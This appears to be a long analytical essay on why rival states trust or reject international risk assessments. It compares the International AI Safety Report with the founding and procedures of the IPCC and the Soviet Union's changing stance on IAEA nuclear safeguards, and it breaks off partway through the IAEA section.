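# How institutional origins shape rival states' trust in international AI risk assessments

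## What does it mean for a rival state to trust an international risk assessment?

In February 2026 China backed the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys what the most capable AI systems can do and what dangers they pose. The United States had backed the first edition a year earlier but did not back the second. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions, and the British government supported them.

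A risk assessment is an organised expert judgement, made for governments, of how likely and how serious a danger is. It does not tell governments what to do about the danger. Governments commission such assessments together when a danger crosses borders and they want to argue from the same facts. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, think a shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but did not guarantee it. They expect AI to be harder than climate change because its effects are more difficult to measure and more closely tied to national strategy.

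Rival states are states that treat each other as military or strategic competitors, as the US and the Soviet Union did and as the US and China do now. They have a further reason to doubt an assessment, because assessments feed into rules, and a rule can slow one competitor more than another. A government may well suspect that whoever organised the assessment intended this.

### Taking part, backing, relying

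A state's "trust" here is shorthand for things its officials do, some of which show much more trust than others.

Participation means that a state sends experts, data or money to a body. American officials participated in the 2026 report by commenting on drafts, but their government then declined to sign it. Participation is weak evidence of trust, since a government can take part for other reasons, such as learning what other participants know or getting a sentence softened.

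Endorsement means that a state formally backs a body or its report. On 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 governments signed the founding agreement of a new intergovernmental body (one whose members are states) in Shanghai. They endorsed it before it had produced any findings. Endorsing a finished report can also commit a government to very little. China backed the report by Bengio and colleagues in February, but the report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

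Reliance, the strongest of the three signs of trust, means that a state acts on a finding it did not produce. Governments rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-linked body that reviews climate science, when they write its findings into national and international policy. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to the high level of political buy-in behind the findings. Between rivals, reliance is most demanding when the finding is about the rival. For example, a government that put off a weapons programme because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had accounted for all of a rival neighbour's nuclear material would be relying on their work for its security.

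Even reliance is hard to judge from outside. A government may cite a finding to justify a policy it already wanted. Officials could also refuse to sign an assessment in public but use its findings in private.

### The five parts of an origin

A body's institutional origin means the circumstances in which it was created. The phrase is vague unless we break it into questions with checkable answers. For the *International AI Safety Report*, those answers come from Pouget and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, and Mila's announcement of the first edition, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Mila is the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

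| Part of the origin | What to ask | The *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Who called for the body? | The British government, at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU |
| Authors of the rules | Who decided how it works and who has the last word on the text? | The British government alone, for the first edition; it gave the chair full editorial control |
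| Funder and host | Who pays, and where do the staff sit? | Britain's technology ministry supported the first edition; the UK AI Security Institute and Mila ran the secretariat of the second |
| Appointer of experts | Who chooses the people who write and review? | Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback only; a writing team under the chair decides the content |
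| Rival's entry | At what stage could the rival come in? | China attended the founding summit and has a nominee on the panel, but had no hand in the procedures |

A Chinese official reading down the right-hand column would see British involvement in nearly every row before the one on experts, and even there the nominees advise while others do the writing. Institutions rarely have a purely national or international origin, so two people can describe the same body as "British" or "international" without either being wrong.

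A state can write in protections for itself only if it joins an assessment while the rules are still open. After that, it has to accept the rules or stay out, however warmly the founders welcome it.

Diplomats behave as though these details matter. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes one dispute over them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some administrative link to the UN's new scientific panel on AI and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree, the negotiators adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides those rules.

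### Salience, credibility, legitimacy

An assessment's origin matters only if it changes how a government reads the result. The best-developed account of how governments do this comes from research on environmental assessments. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues identify three judgements that determine whether an audience changes its thinking or behaviour in response to an assessment: salience, credibility and legitimacy.

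*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains the first three terms in its title with a simple case, starting with one scientist and one decision maker in separate institutions. The scientist may do excellent work on a question the decision maker does not have, or deliver the answer two years late. Information has salience when it bears on a choice the user actually faces, in time to affect it. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the decision maker has to choose whom to believe. Information has credibility when the user finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. The last step adds a second decision maker with different concerns, and rival states are an extreme example of this. Each may question whose problem the experts studied, which options they left out and who picked the experts. The process has legitimacy when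 users see it as unbiased and fair to the various parties.

An assessment can fail for lack of salience even when nobody disputes its science. In November 1995 the UN Environment Programme released the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which ran to over 1,000 pages and drew on more than 1,500 scientists (Cash and Clark, *From science to policy*, 2001). It was meant for the delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions the assessors had asked.

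The early IPCC shows how readers can find a report scientifically sound and still think it unfair. Its founders put credibility first, using peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to ask why the process included so few scientists and perspectives from their countries. A reader could accept every temperature figure in the report and still raise this objection, because it concerns who chose the questions, and more accurate data would not change that.

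Cash and colleagues treat all three as judgements that particular audiences make, so the same report can be credible in one capital but not in another. They add that people who cannot check the science themselves judge it by the process, the participants and the track record of the organisations involved, and lean towards believing what others already believe. An assessment's origin could affect trust mainly through these indirect judgements, which bear on its credibility as well as its fairness. For an official in Beijing or Washington who cannot repeat an expert's work, the organiser's identity is evidence about whether the work is true.

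Cash and colleagues argue that each of the three has to clear some minimum, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. They say the minimum varies by issue and over time, and they do not try to locate it. The idea is useful for diagnosis but hard to test as a theory, because whenever a government ignores an assessment, one can say afterwards that it fell below some threshold. Their field research covered American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. People in those fields have serious disputes, but they do not usually suspect each other of hiding weapons. Applying the framework to military rivals is an extrapolation, probably a reasonable one, that needs to be tested against historical cases.

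Raising one of the three can also lower another. Involving officials in the drafting leads experts to answer more useful questions, but it may make the science look like politics. Excluding officials has the opposite effects. The IPCC and the AI report are near opposite ends of this trade-off. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which wins political support, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions more optimistic for the sake of compromise. The AI report is quick because its chair has the final say, but a dissatisfied government can do little more than register a complaint, as Ireland's representative did by calling the tone of the first, interim version "excessively negative".

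### Four jobs that people confuse

The IPCC, the IAEA and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, do different jobs, though proposals for governing AI often name them as if they were interchangeable models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a commission that would build expert consensus, like the IPCC; an organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, with the IAEA among its precedents; and a joint safety research project modelled on CERN. Unofficial dialogue between experts is a fourth job, and a rival state would have to trust something different in each case.

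Summarising evidence requires the least trust, because a rival with competent scientists can read the same research and check whether it supports the experts' conclusions. The first AI report used only published sources and had no way to take in classified or company-held data. Rivals could therefore check it, but it left out much of what they would most like to know about each other.

The IAEA's safeguards are accounting and inspection measures for checking that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They are a form of verification, which means checking a party's claim with evidence that does not depend on that party's word. The inspected state has to admit outside inspectors, and every other state has to believe what they report. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring of AI across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, although they allow that the major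 powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

In joint research, scientists from several countries produce new findings with shared equipment. States worry less about whether the findings are true than about what the partners will learn from each other along the way. Ho and colleagues also warn that researchers on a joint AI project might not get sufficient access to the models.

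Unofficial dialogue, known as Track II, brings together experts from rival states who do not formally represent their governments. The Pugwash conferences of the Cold War are the standard example. In AI, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* records joint recommendations by leading scientists from East and West, including that states should agree on emergency preparations for advanced AI. Participants can agree on such a text in large part because it does not require any government to act.

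Success at one job is therefore poor evidence of success at another. Physicists from two hostile blocs may run an experiment together for years without anyone learning whether their governments would accept inspectors.

The AI bodies of 2026 are spread across these jobs, and some do none of them:

- The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence on the most capable systems, under an independent chair.
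- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also summarises evidence, over a wider range of subjects. It has 40 members and, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, recount, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, is the body that 29 countries founded that same month; its stated aim is cooperation on AI and its governance in general.
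- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study how to measure their risks. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members, including the US and the UK but not China.
- The US-China talks are official diplomacy between the two rivals. In September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

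### Three explanations

One explanation for why governments accept some assessments and reject others is that they look at who proposed, staffed and paid for the body responsible, and discount the work if a competitor was involved. On this view, a different set of governments would accept the same findings, reached by the same methods, if they came from a different sponsor.

A more cynical explanation is that governments act out of self-interest, backing assessments whose conclusions suit their plans or require little of them, and that their objections about fairness are mostly for show. The environmental research offers some support for this. Cash and colleagues repeat the observation that opponents of an assessment's implications play up scientific uncertainty to attack its credibility. If this explanation is right, a government's attitude toward an assessment body should change when the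 government's policy changes, even if the body has not.

The remaining explanation is that acceptance depends on procedures, such as whether a sceptical government can nominate experts, see drafts, block a sentence or check the data. Pouget and colleagues lean towards this view when they argue that rigour alone does not win political support and that involving policymakers in the drafting is a powerful way to get it. On this view, a body with a suspect founder could earn acceptance by changing its rules, but a body that gave governments no say could not earn it just by having a neutral founder.

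An institution's origin is hard to separate from its design. Origin is who wrote the rules and design is what the rules provide, but those who write rules tend to write ones that suit them, so the two usually go together. Selection is also a problem, since states may join a body only because they already meant to cooperate. Governments that already agree are the most likely to found a body jointly, and its shared origin would then be a result of their trust rather than the cause.

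## Why did governments with opposed interests accept the IPCC?

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsored two bodies to assess climate change, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in 1986 and the IPCC in 1988. The Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin sat on the Advisory Group and chaired the IPCC. Governments mostly ignored the Advisory Group but accepted the IPCC, although the scientific evidence had changed little between the two. The pair is therefore about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of assessments offers.

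### An advisory group without governments

In 1985 scientists from several countries met in Villach, Austria, and concluded that the world would warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than at any time in human history. They attended as individuals, and most came from rich countries. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces what happened next, drawing on interviews with several of the people involved. Agrawala had also worked for the IPCC in 1994 and 1995, which gave him good access and perhaps some sympathy for the institution.

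In July 1986, UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, each named two experts to the new advisory group. The six included Georgy Golitsyn, a Soviet atmospheric physicist, and Syukuro Manabe, who had built his climate models in the United States. So the group had scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and Agrawala calls their credentials impeccable.

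The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases had no link to any government. Its members did not even have to report to the governing bodies of their three sponsors, and one observer compared them to private consultants for the sponsors' heads. Nobody had specified which questions they should answer. They had no budget, and Bolin recalled a group with "no money and no muscle". Pearce and Mahony (2023) describe it as small, underfunded and arguably too far from policymaking to be effective.

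One member eventually got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in the autumn of 1987. The participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala doubts that the science could support such general thresholds, even ten years later. He adds that how much change is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists have no special qualification to make. By the time the workshop papers came out in 1990, the IPCC's first report had overshadowed them. The group met for the last time that year.

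### A compromise in Washington

Governments had begun to replace the group well before those workshops. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just guided the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer to completion and wanted a climate treaty next. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action, and during 1986 a board of American agencies discussed how to respond.

US agencies disagreed about a climate treaty. The Department of Energy argued that the Villach conclusions could not justify one because government officials had not prepared them. Agrawala suspects resentment played a part, because the department was running its own climate assessment and had been competing with the international one for the same scientists. The Reagan administration considered the evidence inconclusive and did not want expensive policies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department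 liked the idea of a treaty, but wanted governments to work through the contested science together first.

US officials settled on proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. People who wanted action on climate change supported this, as did people who wanted to avoid it. The White House could use the mechanism to delay action, while the State Department could treat it as a step towards a treaty.

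American officials also wanted to keep Tolba from controlling the climate issue. He had alienated some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, and both Washington and WMO reportedly feared that he would "capture" climate change as he had captured ozone. They therefore preferred a panel sponsored jointly by UNEP and WMO. In June 1987 WMO's Executive Council, under strong American influence, voted to set one up.

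The council voted a few months before the 1987 workshops and a year before the large Toronto conference of June 1988. Scientists' calls for action may have increased interest in the IPCC, but they did not cause governments to create it. People often tell this story in a different order. Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist who took part in the workshops, wrote, for example, that their recommendations led to the Toronto conference, which in turn gave impetus to the IPCC.

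The political scientist Peter Haas, as reported in Hughes's study of governments' role in the panel, sees the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control over the scientists and the diplomacy. Agrawala's account supports this view of governments' motives, at least for the United States. But Agrawala also gives a reason why a body outside government control would probably have failed. Responding seriously to climate change meant restructuring the energy supply on which most economies depend, and few governments would accept such large costs on the basis of evidence they had not helped assemble. Treaties on acid rain and ozone had started with a coalition of influential governments already in favour, but no such coalition existed for climate change in 1985.

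### How the founders shared out the posts

American agencies drafted most of the new panel's design, but the US government never formally sent the proposal to WMO, partly because its representative there opposed the idea. WMO discussed the text with UNEP and changed it slightly. In March 1988 WMO's secretary-general wrote to ask member governments whether they wanted to be represented. Officials in Moscow or Brasília therefore received an invitation from a UN agency to join a panel that Washington had largely designed. Perhaps an American invitation would have put some of them off, but there is no evidence either way.

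The panel first met in November 1988, and delegates elected officers whom their governments had agreed on beforehand. Bolin, from neutral Sweden, became chairman. Britain's John Houghton took Working Group I, on the science of climate change. The Soviet Union's Yuri Izrael took Working Group II, on its impacts, and Fred Bernthal of the US State Department took Working Group III, on possible responses. Agrawala thinks the choice reflected both the scientific resources and the power of the three countries. The Soviet Union had joined before the rules were settled and held one of the main posts.

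Western scientists voiced concerns about how the Soviets were managing Working Group II, and the panel's steering committee, the Bureau, pressed for a wider range of outside experts to review the group's chapters. Western distrust of the group's Soviet chairman thus led to more checking of the work, without anyone having to remove him.

The IPCC is a limited model for military rivals. The US and the Soviet Union were both large fossil fuel producers, and climate science did not require either to reveal anything about its weapons. The sharpest conflicts inside the panel have been between oil exporters and low-lying islands, and between rich and poor countries.

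Agrawala suggests that the founders' disagreements helped the panel. No single agency or government could control it, so each had a reason to accept an independent scientist as chairman and procedures that bound everyone. Bolin's reputation then attracted other good scientists, whose presence made political pressure easier to resist. Agrawala thinks more united founders might have created a less credible panel. This is speculation from one case, but it suggests that disagreement among founders may help a body more than their neutrality does.

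### From outline to accepted report

The first assessment, which the panel finished in 1990, had no formal rules for peer review. Governments and industry lobbyists scrutinised it closely, and in June 1993 the panel adopted stricter procedures. The main steps are these:

1. Scoping. Governments decide in plenary which reports the panel will write and what they will cover. For the current seventh assessment they agreed on three working-group reports in January 2024 and on the outlines in February 2025, as the IPCC recounts in a January 2026 statement.
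2. Choosing authors. Governments and international organisations nominate experts, and the leaders of each working group choose the writing teams. Governments also elect those leaders, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*. The authors are volunteers.
3. Drafting and review. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and governments and experts comment on a second. For Working Group II's 1995 report, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round, with 20 to 60 of them reading each chapter.
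4. Approving the summary. Government delegates agree every line of the summary for policymakers by consensus. The UN's new panel on AI has no equivalent step.
5. Accepting the full report. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a whole, without negotiating each sentence.

Governments therefore have most control at the beginning and the end. In between, the authors decide what to do with comments, which Agrawala regards as the system's main weakness because a writing team with strong opinions can ignore its critics. Reviewers can also exploit the system. During the second assessment, American industry groups submitted identical comments as individual experts, through non-governmental organisations and as part of the US government's review, which made one minority opinion look like several. Reviewers who agree with a draft seldom write in to say so.

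### What line-by-line approval buys, and what it costs

A government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Approval also means that officials must read the science closely. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, believed that the panel had educated many government officials and made them more willing to negotiate, and that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without it. Ripert was not a neutral witness, since he had chaired one of the IPCC's committees, but few people knew both processes better.

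Some governments came to rely directly on the panel's work. Under the UN climate convention, developed countries report their greenhouse gas emissions using methods that the IPCC developed with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each therefore calculates its own emissions, and interprets other countries' figures, using rules it did not write alone.

Approving an IPCC assessment is slow and unpleasant. At the 1990 session in Sundsvall that approved the first one, a British diplomat saw delegates leave their seats and gather on the podium to shout at each other. They finished at four in the morning, a day late. Much of the argument at these sessions is about emphasis. Developing countries want a summary to stress that rich countries caused most past emissions, while rich countries want it to stress that most future emissions will come from developing countries. Both statements are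 true, so scientific evidence cannot settle which one to stress.

Consensus softens the wording of the IPCC's conclusions. Agrawala finds them vaguer and more heavily caveated than those of the Villach and Toronto meetings, but also much easier to defend scientifically. Because any delegation can object, a bold claim needs very strong support to be accepted.

The delays can make an assessment less useful. In 1994 Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who then chaired the climate negotiations, complained that the IPCC had helped create the convention but would not supply information when the negotiators needed it. The panel began to publish shorter technical papers, which did not need another round of line-by-line approval because they drew on reports that governments had already approved. Agrawala proposed letting a large majority approve summaries, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest,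 but the panel still decides by consensus.

### Developing countries ask for a share

Only 14 countries from outside the OECD attended the panel's first session, which supported the developing countries' complaint that they were under-represented. Bolin shared their concern and told a colleague that many governments did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part.

The IPCC spent $254,000 in 1989 to bring 80 developing-country experts to its meetings, and for years such travel took up almost half of its trust fund's budget. By 1995, 98 non-OECD countries were attending. The 1993 rules required every chapter of the second assessment to have at least one lead author from a developing country, and every working group to have two co-chairs, one scientist from a developed country and one from a developing country.

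Attendance was easier to change than content. Much of the research on impacts still came from a few rich countries, and the authors often drew global conclusions from it. The panel had fewer than eight professional staff at the time and could not create research programmes in countries that lacked them.

Many African governments supported the IPCC, but Brazil and Mexico were suspicious of it. They thought climate change was too closely linked to development for a technical body to handle. In 1990, without waiting for the IPCC to be reformed, they pressed the UN General Assembly to take charge of negotiating the climate treaty. Governments then negotiated in one body and assessed the science in another. This probably made the IPCC easier to accept, because a country could agree to its findings without letting it write the treaty.

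Line-by-line approval gave these countries real power in July 1995. A chapter on the economics of climate change had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Critical reviewers had failed to get these figures changed, but the plenary refused to approve Working Group III's report, the first time governments had done this. They approved it after further negotiation. Agrawala thinks closer supervision of how the authors handled review comments could have prevented the clash. But the refusal gave governments that had doubted the panel's fairness evidence that their objections could stop a report.

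### The disputes of 1995 and 2018

Another dispute that year concerned the chapter in Working Group I's report on whether scientists could detect a human influence on the climate. In Madrid in November 1995, governments approved a summary stating that, on balance, the evidence suggested such an influence, though Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had fought the wording. The chapter's lead author, the American climate scientist Benjamin Santer, then revised it in response to comments from governments and reviewers. The following June, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the panel in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review, because passages expressing doubt had disappeared after the Madrid meeting. Santer and his colleagues replied that the panel's rules allowed the revisions and that the conclusions had not changed.

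Seitz's accusation concerned procedure, so it could damage the report without anyone showing that the finding was false. Agrawala notes that American fossil-fuel lobbyists had by then brought to the IPCC a habit of discrediting whoever reported findings they disliked. But the US government stood by the sentence it had approved. Its chief climate negotiator, Tim Wirth, cited the sentence when he argued that it was time to commit to a binding treaty.

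Governments have also distanced themselves from text they approved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* describes how countries invited the panel, after the 2015 Paris Agreement, to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The panel approved the report's summary in October 2018. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. Delegates eventually welcomed its "timely completion".

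The four governments had approved the summary in a scientific forum, then resisted anything that looked like a commitment when they met in a political one. In approving it, they had accepted the wording as a fair account of the research but had not committed themselves to any action. Separating the scientific body from the political one had made the IPCC easier to join, but it also gave reluctant governments a second place to resist.

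### Three years of argument over a date

The panel's members currently disagree about when to publish its reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments periodically review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", and the second one ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working-group reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Kenya and the military rivals China and India want more time, citing scientific rigour, the burden of reviewing drafts and wider participation.

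The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) quotes an official from a developed country who considered some of these arguments "quite obviously quibbling". But the case for more time has some substance. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, while the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, a group of campaigning organisations that has criticised the faster schedule as "politicising" the science. By October 2026 delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables, all of which would deliver only the physical science report before the technical phase ends. The slowest would deliver the last report in July 2029.

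Both camps appeal to fairness. At the panel's Lima session in October 2025, governments on each side cited the need to include more authors and officials from developing countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. It is therefore hard to infer a government's motives from its use of this argument.

The panel decides by consensus, so neither camp can outvote the other. In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The dispute had by then spread to the budget, because some governments objected that certain spending plans favoured a particular timetable. Without a 2027 budget, the secretariat could not have spent money it already had.

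At an online session in early December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the AR7 timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, telling *Le Figaro* that the panel could continue only "under very difficult conditions". More than 30 African governments had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would hamper their participation. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief, for a second *Q&A* (2026), that fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part.

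The deadlock has weakened the panel, but it is also a sign of the panel's importance, because governments would hardly argue for almost three years about the release date of reports they expected negotiators to ignore.

### The United States leaves

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw from a list of international bodies, including the IPCC and the climate convention. His memorandum appears in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list followed a review he had ordered in February 2025. Trump declared that belonging to or supporting these bodies was contrary to American interests, but he gave no separate reason for leaving the IPCC. He also listed it among organisations outside the UN, although two UN agencies founded it.

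The IPCC replied the next day that participation was voluntary and open to every member of the UN or WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". On that reading, the United States still has the right to return. In practice, it had already left by then. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that the administration had stopped funding the panel and had not nominated authors for its reports. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports that this had put the panel's budget under significant pressure by March.

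American delegates used to help approve each IPCC summary. If they stay away from the seventh assessment, other governments will settle the wording without them. A later U.S. administration could then dismiss the report more easily, because no American official will have agreed to it.

In 2026 the IPCC had the same founders and sponsors, and largely the same procedures, as when American officials helped design it. American policy had changed, which fits the view that governments back assessments mainly when the conclusions suit them. The memorandum is limited evidence for that view, though. Trump used it to withdraw from 66 organisations at once, including the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, so he may not have considered the IPCC's findings, procedures or origins in any detail.

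## Why did the Soviet Union come to support IAEA safeguards after opposing them?

In June 1963, Soviet delegates began voting for the IAEA's nuclear safeguards after resisting them for six years. The agency still had the same founders and statute, and the same great powers sat on its board. The IPCC had likewise changed very little when it lost American support after a change in American policy.

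David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) gives the most detailed account of the Soviet shift. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute as a South African diplomat and then ran its external relations for about 25 years, so he witnessed much of this history and had some stake in how the agency was seen.

### A plan Moscow disliked

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the countries with nuclear weapons give some of their fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor, to a new agency for peaceful use. Fischer explains in *Looking back* that the chief purpose was to shrink the American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow.

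Soviet officials wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. They also saw a technical flaw in the plan. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that it would spread weapons-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later wrote that he had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

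The Soviet Union had already rejected an American nuclear plan, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of the scholarship around ideas such as "an IAEA for AI", reports the view that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. But they did not reject inspection outright. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He seems to have objected at least partly to who would be in charge.

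In May 1954 Washington told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet help. Early the next year, the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Belgium began to draft a statute, and Portugal later joined them. They planned to agree on the text, set up the agency and only then invite other states to join.

In July 1955, before the agency's statute was final, the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* attributes this to Soviet hopes for political influence and scientific collaboration, and to a wish to keep the United States from dominating peaceful nuclear energy worldwide.

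### What the newcomers changed

In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the eight drafters. The twelve finished in eight weeks and kept most of the existing structure, but they changed who would sit on the Board of Governors. This mattered a great deal because the Board has most of the power. It approves inspectors and safeguards agreements, judges whether a state has broken its obligations, and reports violations to the UN Security Council. The annual conference of all members can send back the Board's budget but cannot rewrite it.

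The eight had planned a 16-seat Board, with ten seats for the main suppliers of uranium, fissile material and technical help. India proposed a formula that divided the world into eight regions:

- The five states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" would hold seats for as long as they kept that position. Everyone understood these to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
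- The most advanced state in each region without one of those five would also hold a seat. This meant Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia.
- Belgium would alternate with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland, in two more seats. Another would go to a supplier of technical assistance.
- The conference would elect ten members, with regard to a fair spread of regions.

The Board therefore had 23 seats. Nine of the twelve drafters gave themselves lasting places, and the other three would serve every second year. The formula was self-serving, but it has lasted because it sets a qualification instead of naming countries. China did not join the agency until the 1980s, yet it could take one of the lasting seats without a change to the rule. The Board now has 35 members, 13 from states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil,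 Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

The Soviet Union also obtained a clause requiring the agency to take questions of international security to the Security Council, where Moscow could veto any action against itself or its friends. India inserted a phrase limiting the agency's safeguards rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", but failed to get natural uranium exempted.

When 82 states met in New York that September to approve the text, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha attacked a clause requiring countries to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency. He said it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that received help. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. Thailand, with obvious American encouragement, proposed that any state could ask for safeguards on its own nuclear activities. This provision later became a legal basis for almost all of the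 agency's inspections, though some delegates at the time thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer for inspection.

The agency settled in Vienna, the capital of newly neutral Austria, on the border between the two blocs. As well as inspecting nuclear facilities, it helped countries acquire civilian nuclear technology. According to the Wilson Center's summary of *Inspectors for Peace*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich argues that combining these roles was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy and acceptance, although they look contradictory. Poorer countries could gain from joining, even if they disliked being inspected.

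### The spider's web

Soviet delegates nevertheless attacked safeguards once the agency opened in 1957. Fischer (2007), in an essay the agency reprinted after his death, recalls that they compared safeguards to a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries and stifle their science. He thinks this was partly propaganda, but that Moscow also had real doubts about spreading nuclear technology so widely.

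India made the fairness argument in more detail. The agency would inspect countries that needed foreign help, while the nuclear powers, which already had their plants, would face no inspectors. Under the draft rules, safeguards would also follow each new generation of nuclear material, so a country that once accepted help might never be free of them. Other developing countries feared a world of atomic "haves" and "have-nots", according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. India also wanted to run its CIRUS reactor on uranium that nobody inspected, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. Its objection could be both fair and convenient, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much each motive counted.

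American policy then gave Moscow another reason not to cooperate. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply nuclear technology to Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European states, and to let Euratom inspect its own members. The IAEA's first director general, the American Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American member of the IAEA's Board, warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a stable Western Europe. Fischer considers the effect on Moscow the deal's worst consequence. The Soviet Union could no longer hope to see inside the nuclear industry of West Germany, the country it distrusted most, so it had no reason to help the IAEA's inspectors.

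For the next few years the Soviet Union sided with India and usually lost. In June 1958 the Board rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to put off creating a safeguards division. In January 1959 it approved the first safeguards, on a small Japanese research reactor, by 16 votes to 2. The first general rules, INFCIRC/26, followed in January 1961. They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, too small for most power stations. Under a companion document, a government could refuse any inspector, was entitled to a week's notice, and could decide where inspectors entered the country, which roads they took and who escorted them.

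### June 1963

When the Board voted in June 1963 to extend the rules to reactors of any size, the Soviet Union voted in favour. Its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told his startled colleagues that Moscow had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

Fischer gives three reasons for the change:

- After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the superpowers began looking for common ground on nuclear arms. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963.
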